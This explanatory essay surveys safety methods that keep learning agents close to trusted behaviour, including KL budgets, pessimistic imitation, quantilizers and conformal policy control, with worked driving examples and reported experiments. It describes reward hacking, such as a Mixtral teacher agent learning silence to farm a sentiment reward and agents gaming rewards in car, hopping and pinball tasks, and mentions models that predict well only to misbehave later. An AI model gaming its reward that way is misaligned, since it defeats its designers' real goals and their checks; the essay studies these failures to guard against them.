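Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent can go onto the shoulder with up to 10% probability even if its reference policy perfectly copies a demonstrator who never goes there. Theorem 2 shows that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a limit. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps an action's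 probability at zero if it is zero under the reference policy, and the proposed remedy depends on that property.

### The experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model that was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's words. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (word fragments).

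A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either a strategy's high reward outweighed it or the agent never learned anything. The team therefore built a network that kept the agent within a total KL budget for the episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns left room for many replies, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. The 10-nat agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

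GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Preferred as better | Picked as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% to 11.3% | Base model, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% to 15.3% | Base model, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% to 14.3% |

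The team also trained the agents on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which lowered the divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent, so a developer who watched only the per-token divergence would have wrongly seen an improvement.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can diverge from a predictor once to move it into a simple pattern, then continue that pattern with little further divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence is simple whatever the reward. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

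They did not measure how far the agents had moved from real human conversation, either. They argue that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and that a real teacher would respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence less often than that. This is plausible for teachers but less certain for the text Mixtral learned from, which may include many broken transcripts.

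### Taking the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes the remedy, a pessimistic imitator that keeps the Bayesian models and weights but combines them differently.

1. Rank the models by posterior weight.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where c is a small cutoff chosen in advance. The models that pass form the top set.
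3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

In the example of the traffic jam in the first snow, Model A has a posterior weight of 0.95 and never uses the shoulder. Model B has a weight of 0.05 and uses it 40% of the time. With c = 0.01, both are in the top set, because 0.05 is more than 0.01 × 1.

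| Action | Model A | Model B | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.20 |
| Ease off | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.585 | 0.30 |
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Shoulder | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.00 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.40 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average of its models' predictions, which gives driving on the shoulder a probability of 0.02. An agent that always takes the shoulder therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. If the imitator uses the minimum instead, the shoulder has zero probability and the divergence is infinite, so it exceeds any KL limit.

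The imitator also learns from each request. Model A gives easing off twice the probability that Model B does, so each time the demonstrator eases off, the odds against Model B double. Model B's weight falls from 0.05 to 0.026 after the first such answer, 0.013 after the second and 0.0065 after the third. The last weight is below the cutoff, so the imitator drops Model B and stops asking for help. Only the demonstrator's choices change the weights in this scheme, so the agent can't make Model B more credible by driving on the shoulder.

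The cutoff matters most when the leading model is wrong. If the weights are swapped, Model B has 0.95 and Model A, still the accurate one, has 0.05. With c = 0.01, Model A stays in the top set and blocks the shoulder. Raising c to 0.1 drops Model A from the set, and the imitator then gives the shoulder a 40% probability without asking for help. A lower cutoff is safer but produces more requests for help.

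### What Theorems 3 and 4 guarantee

Theorem 3, which Cohen and colleagues take from the earlier paper, concerns the choice of the cutoff c. If c is below δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior weight of one in a thousand and a 1% risk of dropping the true model, the theorem requires c to be below 0.00001. In practice nobody knows the true model's prior weight, so the designer has to guess it.

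If the true model is in the top set, Theorem 4 guarantees that any policy within a KL budget b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator. This follows because the minimum can't exceed the true model's probability, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. In the table, a policy that always eases off has a divergence of log(1/0.30), or 1.2 nats, from the pessimistic imitator, but only 0.5 nats from Model A. The pessimistic imitator gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the theorem restricts which actions the agent may take, whereas conformal coverage limits how often the set omits the demonstrator's action.

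The minimums in the table add up to 0.60, so a policy that must always act diverges from them by at least log(1/0.60), or 0.51 nats, at every step like this one. A budget of 10 nats would last 19 steps. If two models in the top set each put all their probability on a different action, every minimum would be zero and any action would exceed the budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by handing the choice to a person. They suggest giving zero reward to any sequence that breaks off without an action, so that the agent acts whenever it can stay within its budget.

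### How often the agent needs help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking for help at each step and add up the cubes over infinite time, the expected total is finite. The agent can't keep asking at any fixed rate, since even a constant 1% would make the sum infinite. But it may still ask infinitely often. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would make roughly 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

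The bound on the total is

(number of actions) × c^−3 × (24/w + 12)

where w is the true model's prior weight. For the driving agent, with six actions, w = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, this is about 1.4 × 10^20. At ten decisions a second, the agent could ask about every one of them for more than 400 billion years without breaking the bound. The theorem therefore establishes that requests become rare, but says nothing useful about when.

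The same paper includes a toy simulation with far better results. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are about half a million possible models of the travel agent. A client quits once the recommendations clearly follow the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of recommendations. The true model was among the candidates, though, and the clients' tastes never changed.

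In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the 2021 paper, readers debated the worst case. One commenter described N equally likely models, only one of them right, and N risky decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models select the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model labels the right action catastrophic. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask for help every time, and the number of requests grows as one over the prior weight of the true model. For a realistic human, that weight could be extremely small.

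The reply in the thread conceded the point but called the scenario preposterous. Real models rarely take turns being wrong. Most fail early and together, and each early answer from the demonstrator might eliminate half of them, in which case the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of one over the prior weight. The toy simulation is consistent with this. But the commenter's deeper worry was about models that predict well for a long time in order to misbehave at a chosen moment, and the simulation can't settle that because it included no such models.

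### Costs and partial substitutes

All these results assume that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is unrealistic in many settings, and hope that a close approximation would be enough. That hope has some basis, because one model in the top set can block a bad action by giving it a probability near zero, even if that model is wrong about everything else.

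Computation is a harder obstacle, because the exact method has to track a weight for every candidate model. Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test, so their experiment covers the problem but doesn't test the remedy. An ensemble of separately trained networks is the obvious substitute for the top set. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities. For example, five networks trained on the same recordings could all give the shoulder some probability in snow.

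*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a version that runs on existing models. Its algorithm draws an answer from one of k models chosen at random. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. With Models A and B, s = 1 and a single round, this reproduces the minimum column, with a 40% chance of no action. Three rounds cut that chance to 6.4%. However, more rounds weaken the guarantee, because the probability of an unsafe output can be up to R times the average for the s safest models. The user does not need to know which models those are.

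Pessimistic imitation is hard to apply to language models because even harmless models often assign very different probabilities to the same text. Suppose we take the lower of two models' probabilities for each possible next token, and these minimums add up to 0.95 at every step. A pessimistic imitator built from the two models would then finish a 100-token answer without asking for help only about 0.6% of the time.

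*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of policies, each trained on a separate portion of a dataset of human preferences. The method combines the policies in a worst-case way that favours responses on which they agree. It is pessimistic about what people prefer rather than about what a demonstrator would do, but it shows how to avoid the full Bayesian calculation.

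An agent can also ask for help in unfamiliar states, without keeping a list of models. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* uses a conformal threshold to decide when to ask, while Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the distance from earlier states. They assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. With this and some standard assumptions, they prove that both the number of requests and the agent's total shortfall in reward against its mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent. With n-dimensional states, their bound on the shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times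 as many steps, so the method needs a very compact description of the state.

### Pessimism about the world

The minimum rule grew out of earlier work on agents that are pessimistic about consequences. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has many models of its environment, rather than of a demonstrator. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its posterior weight, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Sometimes it defers to a mentor, which can be a person or a known-safe policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring goes to zero.

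They prove that, for any event in a class fixed beforehand, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. But the guarantee no longer covers an event once a mentor has caused it. If the mentor ever pulls onto the shoulder to let an ambulance through, the theorem no longer covers "the car is on the shoulder", only narrower events such as using the shoulder to overtake. This agent is also intractable.

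In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result from a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a huge loss of −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. If it expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual, and a new plan would bring either 1 or a loss of 99, the plan is worth trying only if the chance of the loss is below one in a thousand. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

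The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that these periods become rare, but this happens slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their theorem has the mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. The universal prior behind the analysis also can't be computed. However, the design removes the KL budget, and the agent maximises expected reward whenever the mentor is not in control.

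### Normal ends by abnormal means

A commenter on Cohen and colleagues' LessWrong post about the 2024 paper objected that people can judge results in many more situations than they can judge methods. People could sensibly reward an AI for winning a chess game or curing malaria, even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps themselves. Another commenter had argued that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. That seems right for driving, where arriving safely and driving normally go together, but much less so for curing malaria.

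Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and say they have no way to reach the very best performance. An agent can outdo its demonstrator by repeatedly choosing the best action the demonstrator might take, but a KL budget limits how often it can do this. If the demonstrator would play the best move in a chess position 20% of the time, an agent that plays it with certainty uses log 5, or about 1.6 nats, of the budget. Forty such moves would use 64 nats, so a budget of 20 nats allows only 12 of them. A hard permitted set that included those moves would allow all 40. Neither method allows a brilliant move that no demonstrator would consider.

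Asking for help doesn't solve this, because the demonstrator then chooses the next action without seeing the agent's plan, so nobody has the chance to approve an unusual but excellent idea. Designers could add an approval step, but safety would then depend on people recognising dangerous plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that even a mentor who would never have stumbled into the danger alone may fail to recognise it.

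## The case for a calibrated limit on how far behaviour shifts

A permitted set doesn't limit how often the agent takes each action inside it. If the trusted policy moves left in one traffic jam out of twenty and the set includes that action, the agent may move left in every jam. A limit on behaviour shift lets the agent take any action the trusted policy sometimes takes, but caps how much more often the agent can take it. Rare actions stay fairly rare, so designers can bound the harm from them without knowing which ones are harmful.

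### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple limit of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in a trusted distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under that distribution.

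Suppose a careful driver in a traffic jam holds speed with probability 0.70, eases off with 0.25, moves left with 0.049 and uses the shoulder with 0.001. The faulty reward ranks the shoulder first, then moving left, holding speed and easing off, so an agent that maximised reward would use the shoulder every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only the highest-ranked 10% of the driver's probability, which is all 0.001 of the shoulder, all 0.049 of moving left and 0.05 of holding speed. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.01 for the shoulder, 0.49 for moving left and 0.50 for holding speed.

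The division by q means that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σₐ new(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ trusted(a) · c(a)

If the driver's choices cause an accident once in 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer's cause one at most once in 10,000, and this bound holds without anyone having to write down the cost function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this cost limit. A bound that holds for every cost function also holds for one that penalizes only a single action, so no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its trusted probability. A strategy earns the most reward within these limits by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches one, as a quantilizer does.

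MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and driving has the same problem. If the agent makes ten independent decisions a second, a 1% chance of using the shoulder at each one becomes a 63% chance over ten seconds, compared with about 10% for the driver. Designers can restore the bound by quantilizing whole sequences of actions. But if q = 0.1 is spread evenly over 100 decisions, the agent can discard only about the worst 2% of the distribution at each one, which leaves little room for improvement.

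*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* avoids repeated choices in its simplest setting, where an agent can stay in any state. The quantilizing agent in that 2017 paper visits every state, lists those whose observed reward exceeds a cutoff, picks one at random and stays there. If 99 states on the list are good and one has a falsely inflated reward, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in the bad state. Few real tasks allow this much exploration before the agent has to behave well.

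*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. It then asks where the trusted heap comes from and how to choose the acceptable risk. Lowering q tends to improve the visible results, so designers may keep lowering it until something suddenly goes wrong.

### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The quantilizer's guarantee concerns harms that the reward omits. Carey (2019) also considers omitted benefits in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Carey splits the designers' real goal into the explicit reward that the agent receives and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k under the demonstrations, the quantilizer's real performance is at least its explicit reward minus k/q.

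Suppose that 95% of a driver's actions have a hidden benefit of 1, such as leaving a gap for merging cars, and 5% have a hidden harm of 19. The two cancel out, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. If the faulty reward favours the harmful 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 chooses only those actions and does 19 units of harm every time. Carey's extended theorem accounts for this harm when hidden benefits have a known upper limit. When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

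Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. A car that should have driven to a finish line earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot that should have moved forward earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring fraction of the human recordings for each task, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

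Ordinary reinforcement learning agents gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because trapping the ball only subtracted from the true score, so the theory did not predict where the method would help most. The best 1% of 380 recordings is only about four games, which may be too few to imitate well.

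### From missed actions to harm

A limit of 1/q caps how much harm can grow, but designers also need to know how much there was to begin with. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) lets them use recorded harm directly. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a set misses the right answer with a loss, a number between 0 and some maximum B that measures how bad an outcome is. The designer chooses a tolerance α for the average loss, so α now limits harm rather than how often a permitted set misses the demonstrator's action.

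The method has a dial λ, and turning it up must never increase the loss in any case. The designer picks the lowest setting at which

(sum of the n calibration losses at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is at most α. Conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 when the set misses the demonstrator's action and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, the sets may miss at most nine of the demonstrator's actions, because (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1, and this again selects the 90th smallest score.

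This doesn't carry over directly to an agent's behaviour. Enlarging a set can only reduce misses, but adjusting a parameter doesn't make an action such as driving on the shoulder less harmful. Prinster and colleagues therefore use the parameter to limit how far the agent may depart from a safe policy. Their method, conformal policy control, sets that limit using records of the safe policy's behaviour.

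### Capping the new policy

The method starts with two policies. The safe policy could be an existing system, or an imitator of a trusted demonstrator, as long as its average harm is already within the tolerance. The new policy can come from any training method and may be reckless. For a cap β, the constrained policy is

constrained(a) = min(new(a), β · safe(a)) / ψ

where ψ is the sum of the minimums over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to one.

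Suppose the new policy in the traffic jam puts 80% of its probability on the shoulder. With β = 2:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | β × safe | Minimum | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.700 | 0.05 | 1.400 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Ease off | 0.250 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Move left | 0.049 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.49 |
| Shoulder | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

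The minimums add up to ψ = 0.20, so dividing by ψ multiplies each by five. The agent then uses the shoulder 1% of the time instead of 80%. The constrained policy gives the shoulder and moving left the same probabilities as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The quantilizer gives the remaining 0.50 to the more rewarding of the two ordinary actions, while the constrained policy splits it between them in the same proportions as the new policy.

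With β = 2, an action can still become more than twice as likely. The shoulder and moving left are both ten times as likely as under the safe policy, because the cap applies before the division by ψ. The limit on the likelihood ratio is β/ψ, here 2/0.20 = 10, and it loosens as the policies overlap less. If the new policy used the shoulder 99.9% of the time and gave the other three actions 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0004, the minimums would add up to only 0.003. The constrained policy would then use the shoulder two-thirds of the time, even with β = 2. A designer who fixed β by hand could easily miss this, but the calibration step accounts for it because it uses the probabilities after the division.

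Language models and protein designers have too many possible outputs to add up all the minimums, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. The agent draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β · safe(a)/new(a)); otherwise it draws again. In the jam, it always accepts holding speed and easing off, accepts moving left 98% of the time, and accepts the shoulder one time in 400. The overall acceptance rate equals ψ, so the agent needs five draws per action on average here. The same two policies can serve users with different tolerances without retraining, although a tight limit can require many draws.

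### Choosing the cap from safe data

The calibration data are actions the safe policy took, each with a label for the harm that followed. To estimate how much harm a different policy would do, the method gives each case a weight w, the action's probability under the constrained policy divided by its probability under the safe one. A harmful action that the constrained policy takes ten times as often counts ten times as much. The estimate for a given β is

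(Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

where w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. As before, the last term assumes that the next case does the maximum harm.

The search starts with a β so small that the constrained policy equals the safe one, then raises it step by step until the estimate first exceeds α. It keeps the last value that passed. Suppose 1,000 decisions from the jam fall in exactly the expected proportions: 700 of holding speed, 250 of easing off, 49 of moving left and one of using the shoulder. Only using the shoulder caused harm, with a loss of 1, and the tolerance is 2%.

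| β | Constrained policy's probability of the shoulder | Weight of the shoulder case | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.98% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 47.6 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 80% | 800 | 88.9% |

At β = 2 the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimate is (10 + 10)/(1,000 + 10), or 1.98%. The search therefore keeps β = 2 and rejects β = 10. About half of the estimate comes from the worst-case term. That term matters most when the sample contains no shoulder case, which would happen in about 37% of samples of 1,000 decisions. A plain weighted average would then estimate zero harm at any β. With the worst-case term, the search would stop near β = 4.1, where the agent uses the shoulder 2% of the time.

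Starting the search at the most cautious setting and stopping at the first failure prevents it from skipping past bad settings to a bolder one that passes by luck. A designer who instead estimates the harm of many candidate policies and deploys the boldest one that passes will tend to select a policy whose harm is underestimated. Suppose 20 policies each do harm 12% of the time, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 8%, so at least one policy will probably pass a 10% limit.

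### Theorem 4.6

Stopping early does not remove the selection effect entirely. Prinster and colleagues construct a related example with three cases, two for calibration and one for testing. Whichever case they hold out, the search picks a setting that is acceptable for the other two but does maximum harm on the held-out one. The average loss comes to one and a half times the tolerance. This can happen because a single case changes which setting the search picks, and their guarantee for policy control includes a term for that sensitivity:

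average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one case replaces another in the calibration data. The theorem assumes that the safe policy's average harm is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and B, that the policies give positive probability to the same actions, and that at least one β passes the test. It makes no assumption about the reward or how the new policy was trained. The proof has four steps.

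1. Pool the calibration cases with the new one, and suppose that someone knows all of them but not which is new. The exact weights are the probabilities that each case is the new one.
2. If the search could use every loss in the pool, it would choose a β with a weighted average loss of at most α.
3. The real search replaces the unknown loss with B and its weight with the largest possible one, so it never chooses a bolder β than that.
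4. The chosen β still depends on which case is new. However, changing β by some factor changes each action's probability by at most the same factor. A β that barely depends on any one case therefore adds little harm, and ε measures how much.

The size of ε matters a lot when the tolerance is strict. With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, a tolerance of 20% gives a guarantee of 24%, which many designers could accept, but a tolerance of 1% gives about 6%. In the traffic jam, losing the single shoulder case raises β from 2 to 4.1, and rare harms will often make β this sensitive. For the related method with dials on losses, Prinster and colleagues show how to lower the working tolerance enough to compensate, and they note that the same approach would work for policies.

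The theorem also requires exact weights, which involve every possible ordering of the data, and twenty cases have more than 10^18 orderings. In practice the team treats all past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the policies used so far. This is exact in the first round if the calibration actions are independent draws from the safe policy, but only approximate in later rounds, because each policy then depends on earlier data. The team also estimates ψ from samples and takes w_max to be the largest weight among sampled actions, which may miss a larger one. The strict guarantee therefore does not cover the method as they run it, and the experiments have to show whether the approximations are good enough.

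### Permitted sets as limits on the ratio

A permitted set also limits the likelihood ratio. If the set admits only actions to which the imitator gives a probability of at least τ, then for each admitted action

new(a) / imitator(a) ≤ 1/τ

because new(a) is at most one and imitator(a) is at least τ. Actions outside the set have a ratio of zero. A cutoff of 0.01 therefore caps the ratio at 100 and the KL divergence at log 100, or 4.6 nats, in each step. Like a KL budget, the cap is relative to the imitator, not the demonstrator.

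For an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, the two limits are the same, because it can keep the ratio within 1/τ only by choosing an action whose probability under the imitator is at least τ. The limits differ when the agent can randomise. With the safe policy from the jam as the imitator, a cutoff of 0.01 rules out the shoulder but lets the agent move left every time, which makes the ratio for moving left 1/0.049, or about 20. The constrained policy moves left 49% of the time and still uses the shoulder 1% of the time.

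The safer choice depends on which actions cause harm. If the shoulder is always harmful and moving left never is, the hard set causes no harm and the constrained policy causes harm in 1% of decisions. If moving left is also harmful one time in ten, the hard set causes harm in 10% of decisions and the constrained policy in 5.9%. A hard set suits harms that come from actions the demonstrator almost never takes, especially when the agent decides many times a second. A ratio limit does better when the agent would otherwise constantly take an ordinary action that is harmless in moderation or only occasionally harmful.

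Other scores give different caps. Discrete BCQ admits actions whose probability is at least τ times the top action's. With six actions, the top one has a probability of at least 1/6, so the ratio cannot exceed 6/τ. With the cumulative score and a threshold of 0.96, the actions ranked below an admitted action share at least 4% of the probability, and none is more likely than the admitted action. With six actions, every admitted action then has a probability of at least 1%, so the ratio is at most 100. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the same calculation gives a cap above a million, so a threshold that keeps the ratio low for a short list of actions may hardly limit a language model. Rules that also admit the action crossing the threshold have no such cap.

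### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues report four sets of experiments. One uses medical questions to test the cautious search alone, without changing the policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four collections totalling about 4,850 entries. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. A filter then removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false.

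Raising the threshold can increase this loss, the share of kept claims that are false. If an answer has a true claim with confidence 0.6 and a false one with confidence 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 keeps both and the loss is 50%. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only the false claim, so the loss is 100%. Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The team tested 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10% over 25 random splits, each using 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The average share of false claims stayed at or below each tolerance, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two established alternatives, often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so the labels may have missed errors it tends to repeat.

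The active learning experiment tested policy control itself. A learner repeatedly chose which record to label next from a dataset on robot arms, aircraft wing noise or medical spending. It favoured records with uncertain predictions, and the team made unusual records more likely to count as infeasible. Over ten rounds, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% tolerance while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without control.

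Each run started with 48 records and used a fifth of them, about ten, for calibration. With ten cases of equal weight, the worst-case term alone puts the estimate at 1/11, or 9%. One infeasible case raises it to 18% and a second to 27%, so at the start a single record could decide whether a policy passed. The method still worked with so little data, which is encouraging. The lower prediction error is less surprising, because the team gave infeasible records noisier labels, so avoiding them gave the learner cleaner data.

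The sequence design experiment is closer to the way developers train language models. The task, which imitates protein design, is to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contains four hidden patterns and no forbidden pairs of neighbours. A genetic algorithm first produced about 100,000 scored sequences. The safe policy was a very small language model, with 14 million parameters, that learned from pairs in which one sequence improved on another. The team then trained it for 20 more rounds with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. They chose this method because earlier work found that it produced many infeasible sequences.

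Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control held it near the chosen tolerance while the scores continued to improve. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. This is good evidence that the cap works in a space of about 10^48 possible outputs, where nobody could list the permitted ones. It is weaker evidence that safety doesn't reduce performance, since a tolerance of 60% lets more than half of the outputs fail, which may be acceptable for a simulated protein but not for a car.

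In the last experiment, an optimiser looked for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with an unknown forbidden region. The safe policy was a bell curve centred in the allowed region, away from the best point. Policy control kept violations well below the 40% tolerance at all three settings of the optimiser's randomness. Without it, the optimiser exceeded 40% at each setting, and its rewards were similar or slightly lower. A designer could have tried more settings, but would have had to commit violations to find out which were acceptable.

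None of the four experiments involved a choice that led the system into a dangerous new situation, as a bad lane change might. The theory likewise assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets does not change.

### What the safe data must contain

Strict tolerances require a lot of data. Suppose every case has the same weight, the maximum loss is 1, and none of the n calibration cases shows any harm. The estimate is then 1/(n + 1), so a tolerance of 0.0001, or one harmful action in 10,000, requires at least 9,999 cases. That is enough only to approve the safe policy itself. If the constrained policy makes some action ten times as likely, w_max is 10 while the other weights still average about one, and the requirement rises to about 99,990 cases. One harmful case with that weight doubles it. For accidents that happen once in a million decisions, the method requires millions of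 labelled decisions before the agent can change much.

As with permitted sets, the guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration samples. Prinster and colleagues consider this reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but less informative about whether an action is safe in a particular case.

The harm must also appear in the safe policy's records, and someone must have labelled it. An action the safe policy never takes causes no trouble, since β times zero is zero and the agent cannot take it either. A rare action whose harm nobody recorded is harder to handle. Designers who forgot to penalise the shoulder in the reward may well have forgotten to count it as harm in the calibration data. The single shoulder case then has a loss of zero, and the search continues until the worst-case term stops it near β = 4.1. With ten times as much data and still no label, it would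 continue to about β = 51, where the agent uses the shoulder in 20% of decisions. A permitted set with a cutoff of 0.01 would exclude the shoulder in either case, because the set depends only on how often the driver goes there.

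## Does covering the demonstrator's actions keep other actions out?

The coverage guarantee limits how often the permitted set leaves out the demonstrator's action, but not how often it includes actions the demonstrator would never take. A set of all six driving actions has perfect coverage in every state, even though it rules nothing out. The set keeps the car off the shoulder only if the imitator gives that action a low probability, and conformal calibration doesn't check whether that probability is accurate.

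A 95% coverage target alone doesn't ensure that even the strangest actions are removed. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that ignores the data and outputs every possible answer with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise. At α = 0.05, this rule would let an agent take any action in 19 states out of 20. It even has 95% coverage in each state separately, which conformal prediction can't guarantee.

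### The set as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, if the data would be surprising were the claim true. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe conformal prediction as such a test. For each candidate action, the null hypothesis is that the n calibration pairs, together with the pair formed by the new state and that action, are exchangeable. The permitted set contains the actions for which the test doesn't reject the null.

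If the candidate is the demonstrator's real action, the null is true, and the coverage guarantee limits the probability of rejecting it to α. If the demonstrator would never take the candidate action, the test should reject it, but the guarantee doesn't determine how often it will. Suppose swerving has a p-value of 0.4 in some state. This means that the imitator scored about 40% of the driver's recorded actions as at least as unusual as swerving in this state. The p-value isn't the probability that the driver would swerve there, which could be zero.

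Lowering α makes type I errors rarer and type II errors more common. *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction* (2025) shows this trade-off for a classical test that decides which source produced a sequence of data.

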